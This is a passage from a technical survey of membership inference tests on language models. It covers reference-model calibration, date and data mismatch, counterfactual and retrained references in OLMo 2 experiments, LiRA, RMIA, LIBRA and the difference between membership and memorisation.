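Non-members look like members when the target's training data covers a subject, language or period that the reference's data does not. The target then predicts every text of that kind better than the reference does, so members and non-members both get high scores. Overlap between the two models' training data causes the opposite error, making members look like non-members.

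A 2024 news article might mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Pythia's training text ends in 2020, so it never contained the name. Suppose Pythia therefore has a loss of 12 nats on the first mention, while a recent model has a loss of only 4. Over a 400-token article, that 8-nat difference adds 0.020 nats per token to the score, nearly as much as the 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure to a whole document. Any other article that mentions ChatGPT would get much the same boost.

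### Subtracting the score of matched non-members

To correct for this, the tester also scores matched non-members, which are texts from the same source and period that the target did not train on. Suppose the target's loss is lower than the reference model's by an average of 0.20 nats per token on the candidates and 0.17 on the matched non-members, with both models' total losses on each text divided by the same number of tokens. The target has a 0.17 advantage on articles of this kind that it did not train on, so the tester can attribute at most 0.03 to membership. If the candidates cover newer topics than the non-members, part of that 0.03 also comes from the target's familiarity with those topics.

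Ilić and colleagues make the same split for each token. They write the difference between target and reference as M + G, where M is the effect of training on the text itself and G is the effect of training on other texts. M is zero for non-members, so their scores estimate G. In one check, they sorted texts into five groups by difficulty and averaged the differences at the tokens where the target's top guess was wrong. Members averaged 0.312 in the easiest group and 0.279 in the hardest, while non-members averaged 0.041 and 0.005. G was small in this check because the reference was the target's original model, but it was still about eight times larger for the easiest texts than for the hardest. Non-members should therefore match the candidates in difficulty as well as in source and date.

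The corrected figure is a difference between two averages, so it has a sampling error. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 articles per group give a standard error of 0.014, which puts the corrected figure of 0.03 about two standard errors above zero. With 25 articles per group, the standard error is 0.028, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The corrected score is very weak evidence about a single article. A candidate that scores 0.20 is only 0.3 standard deviations above the non-members' average. If non-members' scores follow a normal distribution, about 38% of them are at least that high.

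Non-members from 2024 are hard to find. Articles published after the target's training data ends are certainly non-members, but they come from a later period than the candidates. Unpublished articles from the same newsroom and months would be a closer match, if the publisher has any.

### How predictions change after the training data ends

Meta's first two LLaMA models show how a difference in dates affects scores. The first was trained mostly on text from 2017 to 2020, and Llama 2 on text up to September 2022. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how far each model could compress text from every month between 2017 and late 2023. A text's compressed size follows from its log-likelihood, so a gap of one percentage point in compression rate equals 0.08 bits per byte.

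The two models compressed BBC front-page news about equally well up to the start of 2020. After that, the first model's compression quickly got worse, while Llama 2's held steady until September 2022 and then also declined sharply. If the first model had been the reference for Llama 2, scores on BBC articles would have been close to zero until early 2020 and then risen. Some of that rise could reflect real membership, since Llama 2 may have trained on some of the articles from 2020 to 2022.

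Li and colleagues also found that models that performed equally well on older text could differ widely on newer text. A reference that matches the target on articles from 2019 may therefore be a poor match on articles from 2024. The size of the problem depends on the source, because the models generally performed better on new arXiv papers than on new journalism or code.

The gap keeps growing with time. *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, moving the training period back six months each time, and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity kept rising as the training text got older. Pythia's disadvantage is therefore probably larger on text from 2025 than on text from 2022, and "written after 2020" is too loose a date match for non-members.

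A developer's stated cut-off may not apply equally to every source. *Dated Data* (2024) estimates the effective cut-off for one source, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. The tester averages the model's perplexity on documents from each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and takes the month with the lowest average as the estimate, though the low point is often spread over several months. Running this on both target and reference shows the period in which the target has an advantage. Raw perplexities from unrelated models aren't comparable, so the tester rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. The rescaled values are useful for dating but not for membership scores.

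### Non-members from a later period

Researchers have often tested membership scores on members from before the target's cut-off and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues measured how much this inflates the results. They kept Wikipedia articles from the Pile as members and replaced the usual non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile:

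| Score | Same-period non-members | Non-members from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference (StableLM) | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbouring texts | 0.520 | 0.626 |

The target was the same in both columns, so the higher AUCs say nothing about how much it had memorised.

The AUC also rose as the non-members got newer. On arXiv papers, with StableLM as the reference, the AUC never exceeded 0.555 when the non-members came from the same period as the members. It was 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 and 0.795 with non-members from June 2023. The Pile's arXiv collection ends in July 2020, but the AUC could still jump this much with papers from the following month because the members come from the whole collection and are typically much older. Duan and colleagues also downloaded the new papers by a different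 method from the Pile's, although they believe both methods give the same text.

They suspect that the later rise comes partly from changes in topic, such as the growth of research on language models, and partly from details that reveal a paper's age, such as dates and references. The share of word sequences that the papers had in common with the Pile barely changed between 2020 and 2023, so it can't explain much of the rise.

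Thresholds set on newer texts also fail on ordinary ones. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged 1% or 10% of the newer non-members, then applied them to non-members from the Pile's own period:

| Non-members used to set the threshold | Plain loss, 1% threshold | Reference, 1% threshold | Plain loss, 10% threshold | Reference, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, August 2020 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 24.1% | 23.3% |
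| arXiv, June 2023 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Wikipedia, from August 2023 | 9.8% | 7.5% | 30.0% | 34.1% |

A tester who set the reference-score threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on the June 2023 papers would flag 9.4% of non-members from the target's own period. The target predicts the newer papers badly, so they score low, and a threshold that few of them pass is too low for papers from the target's own period.

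The date of the reference's data probably makes this worse. If both models' data ended in 2020, both would predict 2023 articles badly, and much of the date effect would cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. But StableLM's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so it had trained on more recent text than Pythia, though not on the non-member articles, which were created that August. Subtracting its score therefore pushes the non-members further below the members. Duan and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it with an older reference.

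Recent texts score too low when the reference is newer than the target, and too high when it is older, as when Pythia is the reference for a current model. A reference whose training data ends at about the same time as the target's largely avoids both errors.

Date-split benchmarks are still in use. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, introduced a score based on how far each actual token falls below the model's top guess, and tested it alongside other scores on date-split and same-period benchmarks. On WikiMIA, which separates Wikipedia articles by date, plain loss had an AUC of 0.658 for Pythia-12B and the new score had 0.750. On the same-period Wikipedia set that Duan and colleagues built, the figures were 0.535 and 0.586. The two benchmarks use different articles, so date may not account for the whole drop.

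### How similar the reference's data must be

Mattern and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of references in 2023. They trained GPT-2 further on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts, and used equally many texts from the same dataset as non-members. They then compared several references, all based on GPT-2:

- The best-matched reference trained on a third portion of the same dataset, with no texts in common with the target's portion.
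- Two others trained on data that a tester might plausibly find. For news, these were summaries from other categories of the same collection, and summaries from a different collection with largely the same categories. For tweets, they were one set about mental health and one labelled for offensive language.
- The last was the original GPT-2, with no further training.

These are the TPRs at 1% FPR:

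| Reference | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Similar data, first set | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Similar data, second set | 4.8% | 6.6% | – |
| Original GPT-2 | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| None (plain loss) | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Training reference models on similar data gave only a small part of the benefit of training them on the same dataset. For news, the better of the two similar sets closed about a twentieth of the gap between the original GPT-2 and the best-matched reference. The similar tweet sets were much smaller than the target's training set, which may have made those references less effective, but the similar news sets were the same size as the target's. The researchers kept whichever version of each reference gave the best test results, so the figures are more likely to overstate the references' performance than understate it.

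Members and non-members came from the same dataset in this experiment, so a constant advantage for the target over the reference would not have hurt the test. The references did badly because the target's advantage varied from text to text. Matched non-members let the tester set the right threshold, but they don't remove this variation. A test with a poorly matched reference and well-matched non-members can therefore have an accurate false-positive rate and still miss nearly all the members.

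On unseen news, the original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 56.8 and the target had 30.0, a difference of 0.64 nats per token. On tweets the difference was 0.86. When Mattern and colleagues trained references for different lengths of time, the test worked best when a reference's perplexity on unseen text was about the same as the target's. Most of the improvement came only when the two perplexities were very close.

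A tester can therefore measure similarity instead of judging it by topic. The first check is whether the target and reference predict the matched non-members about equally well in bits per byte. If the average score among those non-members is high, familiarity is inflating the scores. The second check is how much the reference score varies among them, because a wide spread means the test will miss members. The percentages won't carry over to pretraining, where the traces are weaker.

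### Code, file formats, filtering and language

On code, a reference model can remove a misleading difference between members and non-members. Duan and colleagues got their highest plain-loss result on GitHub files, with an AUC of 0.678 for the 12-billion-parameter target, but the reference score gave only 0.559. They suspect that GitHub members were no easier to detect than members from other sources. Code is so repetitive that their overlap filter had left mostly unusual files as non-members. A stricter overlap limit raised the plain-loss AUC to 0.878 but the reference AUC only to 0.615, the same pattern as on PubMed Central. The reference model, StableLM, had trained on plenty of code, so it probably had high loss on the unusual files too, and comparing against it cancelled most of the difference. A reference trained on little code might not have had this effect.

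A difference in file format can make two groups of documents distinguishable even when the documents are of the same kind. In one part of their experiment, Banaei and colleagues used text derived from LaTeX for the papers they added to the training data and text extracted from PDF files for the papers they held out. A model trained on neither group separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When they scored all the papers in the same format, the AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. Candidates and non-members should go through the same conversion before scoring.

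Filtering causes a less obvious mismatch. Developers often train only on documents that pass a quality filter, so the rejected documents are convenient non-members but tend to be of lower quality. For example, OLMo 2's developers kept code from GitHub projects with at least two stars and Stack Exchange questions with at least three votes. To address this, Shi and colleagues took members from just above each cut-off and non-members from just below it. They also matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, date.

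They then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones to see how much the matching mattered. The AUC of individual scores changed by as much as 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of plain perplexity rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31. A tester therefore can't assume that a mismatch always raises the AUC, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. None of these scores used a second model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good reference model would have helped.

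Differences in language have received much less attention. The Pile is almost entirely English, so a target trained on a large amount of German should predict nearly all German text better than Pythia does, perhaps by more than any of the gaps above. Ilić and colleagues included German web pages in their tests, but their reference was the target's own original model, so the two didn't differ in this way. Until somebody measures the effect, a tester should use non-members in the same language as the text being tested and avoid pooling scores across languages.

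### Setting a threshold for each kind of text

When candidate texts come from several kinds of source, a single threshold is usually wrong for most of them. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, unseen arXiv papers scored higher than other non-members because the target model had trained on many other arXiv papers that the reference model had not seen. These papers' scores set the overall threshold, so the test flagged members from other sources only if they scored as high as an arXiv paper.

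Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text, still at a 1% false-positive rate, raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 16.5%. Most of the improvement came from Stack Exchange posts, where the test caught 52.0% of members. It caught 8.5% and 12.7% in two groups of Wikipedia pages, and 5.5% in full arXiv papers. These rates are less stable than the overall one because only a few non-members determine each threshold. They also depend on a nearly exact counterfactual.

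Testing more documents doesn't correct a mismatched comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that the target had never trained on with Stack Exchange non-members, and the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Averaging over a set reduces the random variation between documents but not the advantage shared by the whole group, so a larger set makes the wrong answer look more certain.

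Learning the adjustment from other kinds of text hasn't worked well either. Shi and colleagues trained tests on labelled examples, and the best one had an average AUC of 0.68 when the examples were of the same kind as the test texts. The AUC fell to 0.61 when the examples came from the other eight kinds in the benchmark.

### Adapting the reference

The tester can also train the reference further on text like the candidates. For example, continuing Pythia's training on other news from 2024 would expose it to that year's names and events. This could reduce the variation between texts, which matched non-members cannot do. But Mattern and colleagues' results suggest that the new training text has to match the candidates very closely to be worth the effort.

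A tester who has no text like the target's training data can use the target to generate some. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2023) proposes prompting the target with short passages from a public dataset on the same subject, then training a copy of the original pre-trained model on the continuations.

Ilić and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 XL, which they had trained further on news articles. They used up to 10,000 prompts and trained the reference for four passes over the generated text. These are the AUCs of their own score with different references:

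| Reference | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 XL | 0.895 |
| GPT-2 XL adapted on the target's output | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 XL adapted on Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT2, a much smaller model | 0.789 |

Adapting the reference to the target's output gave no benefit, and adapting it to the wrong kind of text did some harm. In the *LoRA-Leak* experiments, the original model also worked better as a reference than an adapted one. Both studies had access to the original model, so there was little mismatch for adaptation to correct. The mismatch is much larger when the target is recent and the reference dates from 2020. Adaptation might help more in that case, but neither study tested it.

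Adapting the reference model can also reintroduce overlap between its training data and the candidates. News from 2024 may include the candidates themselves or syndicated copies of them, and training the reference on it would then partly cancel the evidence of membership. Text generated by the target carries a similar risk because it may contain passages that the target memorised. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) criticises an extreme case, a method that trains its reference on the test samples, and warns that this may bias the evaluation.

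The tester should therefore keep the adaptation texts separate from both the candidates and the matched non-members, and search them for near copies of either. The tester can stop training once the reference model predicts another small sample of non-members about as well as the target does. The matched non-members are still needed, because adaptation is unlikely to remove the whole difference between the two models.

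If adaptation works, its main benefit is that the tester needs fewer texts. In the example of the 2024 articles, suppose adaptation lowers the non-members' average from 0.17 to 0.04 and the standard deviation in both groups from 0.10 to 0.05, while the candidates still score 0.03 higher than the non-members on average. Then 25 articles per group give the same standard error for that difference, 0.014, as 100 did before.

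## Closer references: earlier checkpoints, retrained models and ensembles

A public model from another developer differs from the target in its data, tokeniser and training recipe, and matched non-members correct only part of the resulting error. A closer reference could be an earlier checkpoint of the target, a second model trained by the same recipe, or a large group of such models. Banaei and colleagues compared the first two using one target and one set of documents. Their experiment is the best evidence so far on how much a closer reference helps.

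### The OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues re-ran the final stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, starting from the published checkpoint. The model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and this stage added 50 billion more while the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Their re-run was the target, and the Allen Institute's released model was the exact counterfactual.

The documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Within each source, the researchers grouped documents of similar length, sorted each group by bits per byte under the starting checkpoint, and paired adjacent documents. They then chose one document from each pair at random to go into the training data. There were 7,814 pairs, and the inserted text came to 67 million tokens, or 0.135% of the stage's tokens. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and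 one was inserted once.

A document's gain is its log-likelihood per token under the target minus its log-likelihood per token under the counterfactual. For each pair, the researchers calculated

effect of membership = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner.

If the inserted document gains 0.060 and its partner gains 0.040, the effect of membership is 0.020. The partner gains too because the target trained on thousands of other inserted documents, some of them similar to the partner. Across the 4,832 pairs, the average effect was 0.022 nats per token, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of them.

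### How much each reference helped

The table shows how well the reference score separated inserted documents from their partners. The fourth column uses the standardised ratio, which is the score divided by its standard error. The fifth uses the plain score with a separate threshold for each kind of document. The last column gives the number of matched pairs a tester would need to have an 80% chance, at the 5% significance level, of detecting that a collection was in the training data.

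| Reference | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR, standardised ratio | TPR, separate thresholds | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain likelihood) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – | – | – |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 87 |
| Retrained with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 13 |

Of the scores that need no reference, "surprise" did best, with an AUC of 0.566.

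The earlier checkpoint is the only one of these references that anyone can download and use immediately. It raised the AUC, but at a 1% false-positive rate it identified no more members than plain likelihood did. The checkpoint had not trained on the final 50 billion tokens, so the score also includes the effect of what the target learned from them, which varies by document.

The average effect divided by its standard deviation across pairs was 0.71 with the counterfactual and 0.27 with the checkpoint. The number of pairs needed is proportional to the inverse square of this ratio, so a test using the checkpoint needs nearly seven times as many pairs.

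The retrained reference was a second run by the Allen Institute that started from the same checkpoint as the counterfactual and used the same data in a different order. It kept 92% of the counterfactual's advantage over chance. The two runs typically differed by only 0.0075 nats per token on documents that neither had trained on.

The retrained reference did much worse than the counterfactual in one column, catching 8.2% of members with separate thresholds against 16.5%. Most of the members caught with separate thresholds were Stack Exchange posts. Their scores vary little, so a small difference between seeds probably matters more for them than for arXiv papers.

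A tester would struggle to build a reference this good, because it requires the developer's exact data, minus the texts in question, and the checkpoint to start from. This reference also shared 4 trillion tokens of earlier training with the target. To test for a text from that earlier training, a tester would have to train a model from the beginning, with different starting weights, and nobody knows how much less closely that model would match the target.

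Banaei and colleagues did not test an unrelated model, such as Pythia, as a reference. The checkpoint they used as a reference shared all but about the last 1% of the target's training and still gave an AUC of only 0.603, so Pythia would probably do no better on these documents.

### Why the best reference still missed most members

Membership had a real effect by almost any statistical standard, but the standard deviation across pairs, 0.031 nats per token, was larger than the average effect.

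Much of that variation came from the other inserted documents. Never-inserted arXiv papers gained 0.042 nats per token, and membership added another 0.023. An inserted arXiv paper therefore gained about 0.065, roughly two-thirds of which did not come from its own membership. Among other never-inserted documents, Wikipedia pages gained 0.011 and Stack Exchange posts 0.007. The arXiv papers may have gained the most because arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text.

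The gains were also uneven, so a threshold set on other arXiv papers could not fully correct for them. Across all the held-out partners they averaged 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.029, nearly four times the variation between seeds. (Small differences in how the two runs used their hardware may account for some of this.)

The counterfactual is therefore not quite exact for any single document, because it lacks all the inserted documents. A model that lacked only one of them would avoid most of the uneven gains and could do better than 0.767. In practice, though, a developer who trained on one article from a newspaper usually trained on many others, and a tester's reference will lack those too.

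The standardised ratio corrects only for noise between tokens, which made up 45% of the variance for the short Wikipedia and Stack Exchange documents but only 9% for arXiv papers. With separate thresholds, it raised the share of members caught from 8.5% to 28.5% in one group of Wikipedia pages and from 12.7% to 50.8% in the other. For arXiv papers, the share rose from 5.5% to 12.5%.

Scoring more text eventually stops helping for the same reason. On arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 when the researchers scored only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of each paper raised the AUC by another 0.003.

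Computing Min-K% under both models and subtracting one score from the other also improved results. With the counterfactual model as the reference, this gave the highest AUC in the study, 0.816, and a TPR of 5.0% at 1% FPR. Doing the same with Min-K%++ lowered the AUC to 0.665, although Min-K%++ had done better than Min-K% when neither used a reference.

Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping non-members to about 5% of the documents they flagged. Half the documents in their candidate lists were members. With the plain reference score, they flagged no documents. With the standardised ratio, they flagged 54 of the 4,832 members on average, along with 3 non-members. When they screened each kind of document separately, they flagged 617 members and 17 non-members with the plain score, but 593 of those members were Stack Exchange posts.

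### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Individual detection becomes realistic when the target has trained on a text several times. These are the results for arXiv papers, with the counterfactual as the reference:

| Copies inserted | Effect (nats per token) | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The rates for repeated papers are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs, so one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold. Members are also still hard to pick out when they are rare. If one candidate in 500 is a member, only 13% of the papers flagged at the eight-copy rate would be members.

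The effect of a single exposure fades as training continues. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates, the effect was 0.084 nats per token at the next saved checkpoint, and 21% of it remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, the effect started at only 0.022, because the learning rate had fallen, but 82% of it remained. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so the fading is almost undetectable from the final model alone. With a different learning-rate schedule, the smaller initial effect and higher retention of later documents might not cancel out.

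Saved checkpoints of the target can therefore be worth testing, if the developer has published them. For the early documents, the signal was nearly five times as strong soon after exposure as at the end of training. However, the researchers measured it by comparing the target and the counterfactual at the same step, so a tester would need a reference at a similar point in training.

Most people use models that have been trained further as assistants, and this training did not erase the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both the target and the counterfactual through the Allen Institute's full recipe, which trains on example conversations, then on preferences between answers, and then uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The average effect dropped to 70% of its original size after the first step but recovered to 89% by the end. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while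 the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 3.8% to 4.7%.

The recipe did change which documents stood out, as the effects before and after it had a correlation of only 0.32. Stack Exchange posts lost most of their advantage. Their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers rose slightly from 0.718 to 0.737. These figures also depend on a counterfactual model that went through identical post-training. A tester who compares an assistant with a reference without that training adds another mismatch to the score.

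### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

A single reference, however close, gives one estimate of what the target would have scored without the text. It cannot show how much that estimate would vary from one training run to another. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper, uses many references to measure this variation for each text:

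1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts that includes the candidates. For any one candidate, about half of the references are "in" models, which trained on it, and half are "out" models, which did not.
2. Record the candidate's log-likelihood under every reference.
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores from the "in" models and another to the scores from the "out" models.
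4. Find the candidate's log-likelihood under the target, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.
5. Flag the candidate if this ratio exceeds a threshold set on known non-members.

Suppose that the "in" models give a text an average of −2.45 nats per token and the "out" models −2.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. The target model gives it −2.46, which is half a standard deviation from the "in" average and two from the "out" average. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a score near this value is about 6.5 times as likely from a model that trained on the text as from one that didn't.

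Training "in" models takes extra work, so there is also a version, called offline LiRA, that uses only "out" models. It measures how unusual the target's score would be for a model that never trained on the text:

z = [L(target) − average L(out models)] / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the text's scores across the "out" models. In the example, z is 0.04/0.02 = 2. For another text with the same difference of 0.04 but a σ of 0.08, z would be only 0.5. The plain reference score can't distinguish these two texts.

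A tester with only one reference model can't estimate σ, which measures variation between models, and has to assume the same value for every text. LiRA then ranks texts in the same order as the reference score, because dividing every difference by the same number doesn't change their order. The standardised ratio doesn't supply σ, because it measures variation between the tokens of one text.

Public models are only a partial substitute. The ten PolyPythias seeds would give a standard deviation for each text, but all ten models were trained on the same collection. The estimated σ would probably be far too small because it would leave out the variation due to different training data, which was much larger than the variation due to the seed in the OLMo 2 experiment.

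### Thousands of references

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* tests LiRA with a very large number of reference models. The researchers trained over 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from C4. The figures here come from the November 2025 version of the paper.

They first varied the number of reference models for a 140-million-parameter target trained on about 7 million documents. With 64 "in" and 64 "out" models, the AUC was 0.678. The percentage gains they report imply an AUC of about 0.56 with one model of each kind and 0.63 with eight. Doubling from 128 of each kind to 256 added only 0.2%.

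Using 128 references in total, they then tested targets of other sizes. Each had trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute:

| Target's parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10M | 0.592 |
| 85M | 0.699 |
| 140M | 0.678 |
| 302M | 0.689 |
| 489M | 0.547 |
| 604M | 0.654 |
| 1,018M | 0.553 |

No target reached 0.7, and model size had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that chance differences between training runs may partly explain the unevenness. When they instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million documents, the larger ones were consistently easier to test.

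A high score was still unreliable evidence that an individual document was a member. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter target, 713 were members. A random 1,000 would have included about 500, because half of all the candidates were members.

Repetition raised the AUC here too. Over ten passes through the same data, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. For a 44-million-parameter model, one pass through a dataset gave 0.620 and two passes through half of it gave 0.744, although the total amount of training was the same.

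The 128 references here did worse than a single counterfactual did for OLMo 2, which suggests that one very close reference can be more useful than many looser ones. The experiments used different models and documents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the OLMo 2 counterfactual shared more than 99% of the target's training data, while each reference here trained on its own random half of the pool and shared only about half of the target's. Averaging over many references reduces the error from that difference but can't reproduce the particular mixture the target trained on.

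### Verdicts that change from run to run

The same researchers tested whether shuffling the training data differently would change LiRA's classification of a document. They trained 127 versions of a 302-million-parameter target model on the same 500,000 or so documents, varying only the order, and tested every version with the same 128 reference models. The overall AUC varied little, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

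Individual verdicts were much less stable. At a 2% false-positive rate, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the test flagging each of these documents in 52 to 75 of the 127 versions. Under a looser definition of instability, where at least 35 versions disagreed with the majority, 39.8% of members had unstable verdicts. Even at a stricter 0.1% false-positive rate, about 15% of the true positives were for documents whose verdicts behaved like coin flips.

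The researchers conclude that a correct verdict on such a document does not amount to reliable knowledge about it, since the test would not have flagged it after another equally plausible training run. This is a fair warning against treating a flag as a stable property of the document, but the flag is still useful evidence. Only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts, because nearly all of them score well below the threshold. A document that the test flags half the time is therefore much more likely to be a member than one it almost never flags. The instability mainly undermines negative results, because many members that the test misses would have been flagged in another run.

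### RMIA, a test for fewer references

The robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, is designed to need fewer references. As *Exploring the limits* describes it, the tester divides the candidate text's score under the target by its average score under the references, then does the same for a large population of ordinary texts. The final score is the share of ordinary texts for which the candidate's ratio is at least γ times theirs, where γ is a set factor.

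For example, if γ is 1 and the candidate's ratio is at least as high as those of 9,900 of 10,000 population texts, its score is 0.99. This makes the score easy to interpret, but the population doesn't change how candidates rank. All candidates are compared with the same population, so a higher ratio never produces a lower score. In one of the experiments, leaving out the population gave nearly the same AUC. With a single reference, RMIA therefore ranks texts by comparing two models, much as LiRA does.

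The population's size also limits how strict the test can be. With 10,000 texts, the score can't distinguish false-positive rates below one in 10,000, and a larger population takes more computation.

Whether RMIA or LiRA is better depends on the number of reference models. On the 140-million-parameter target, with four "in" models and four "out" models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594 for LiRA. With 16 of each they were about equal, and with 64 LiRA was ahead, at 0.678 against 0.658. LiRA also seemed better with only one or two of each. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, call RMIA the state of the art and build a new test on it. Shokri is one of RMIA's inventors, and the label fits better when there are few reference models than when there are many.

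### Cheaper references for fine-tuned targets

Close references are much easier to get when the question concerns fine-tuning data, because the base model is an earlier checkpoint of the target. Ilić and colleagues' results with GPT-2 XL show that the base model works far better as a reference than the earlier checkpoint of OLMo 2 did. Compared with training on 50 billion tokens, fine-tuning leaves stronger traces of each text and changes the rest of the model less.

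Using the base model as the reference does not correct for what the target has learned about the style and subject of the fine-tuning data. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* introduces SPV-MIA, which tries to correct for this with a reference fine-tuned on the target's output. The researchers wanted to avoid outside data because, in their trial, a test with a fine-tuned reference got much worse as the reference's data became less like the target's.

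SPV-MIA also changes the score. It compares the text's probability with the average probability of paraphrases, under both the target and the reference:

score = [average p(paraphrases) − p(text)] under the target − [the same quantity] under the reference.

A low score is evidence of membership because it means the original wording stands out from its paraphrases more under the target than under the reference. The 2023 version of the paper reports an AUC about 23.6% higher than the best competing test, across four models and three datasets. This figure covers the new score and the new reference together, so it doesn't show how much the reference contributed. Ilić and colleagues got no benefit from such a reference.

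The newest shortcut gets many references from a single training run. Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, start from LoRA fine-tuning, in which the small set of added weights is called an adapter. Their method, LIBRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an adapter on texts similar to the target's data but not overlapping with it.
2. Keep training at a constant learning rate, and save the adapter at regular intervals.
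3. Calculate the average of the saved weights and how they vary, and draw 15 new adapters at random from a normal distribution with those properties.
4. Attach each adapter to the base model, score the candidate under all 15, and compute z as in offline LiRA.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on models that answer questions about images, using business invoices and medical scans. The invoice results below show the TPR at a 3% false-positive rate for the model Qwen2-VL:

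| Method | Training runs for references | Real invoices | Synthetic invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 4 | 40.7% | 8.0% |
| RMIA | 4 | 36.0% | 9.3% |
| LIBRA | 1 | 38.3% | 16.0% |

On real invoices, LIBRA roughly matched methods that needed four times as many training runs, and on synthetic invoices it outperformed them. Its largest advantage on real invoices in this setting was with another model, DeepSeek-VL2, where it identified 14.0% of members, compared with 5.3% for the best competing method.

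The sampled adapters rank documents by difficulty much as independently trained ones do, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their average scores and those from four separate runs. But the samples all come from one run and vary too little, so σ is too small and z too large. When the researchers used the normal distribution to set thresholds for a 3% false-positive rate, the actual rate was 12.7%. Widening the spread of the samples reduced it to 9%. A tester should therefore set the threshold on known non-members here as well.

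LIBRA also depends on a good match between the target's adapter and the references' adapters. Its TPR on real invoices fell from 38.3% to 5.7% when the target used LoRA-XS, a variant with about 10,000 trainable weights, and the references used ordinary LoRA with about 5 million. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on text-only models or on pretraining data. In pretraining every weight changes, so there is no small adapter to sample from and no shared base model to keep the references close to the target.

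## Reference models in tests of memorisation

A membership test checks only whether a text was in the training data. Copyright and privacy disputes often depend on other questions, such as whether the model can reproduce the text, or how much training raised the text's probability under the model. The answers can differ for the same model. In one experiment in *How much do language models memorize?*, a plain loss test identified members almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 where guessing would score about 0.5, yet the model could not complete any of its training sequences from their openings.

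A model can also produce a text it never trained on. The same paper gives the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and states the answer. A model good at arithmetic could produce all 31 digits without having seen them.

The average effect of one exposure is far too small to make a model reproduce a text. A gain of 0.022 nats per token adds up to 1.1 nats over 50 tokens, which triples the probability of the passage. If that probability was 10⁻²⁰ before training, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ afterwards, and the model is still extremely unlikely to output the passage.

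### The prefix-and-continuation test

Researchers usually test whether a model can reproduce a passage by giving it the opening, called the prefix, and checking whether it generates the continuation. Biderman and colleagues tested the Pythia models with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation, using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token. They describe the two lengths as largely arbitrary, and say that trying every reasonable pair would have taken about as much compute as retraining all the models.

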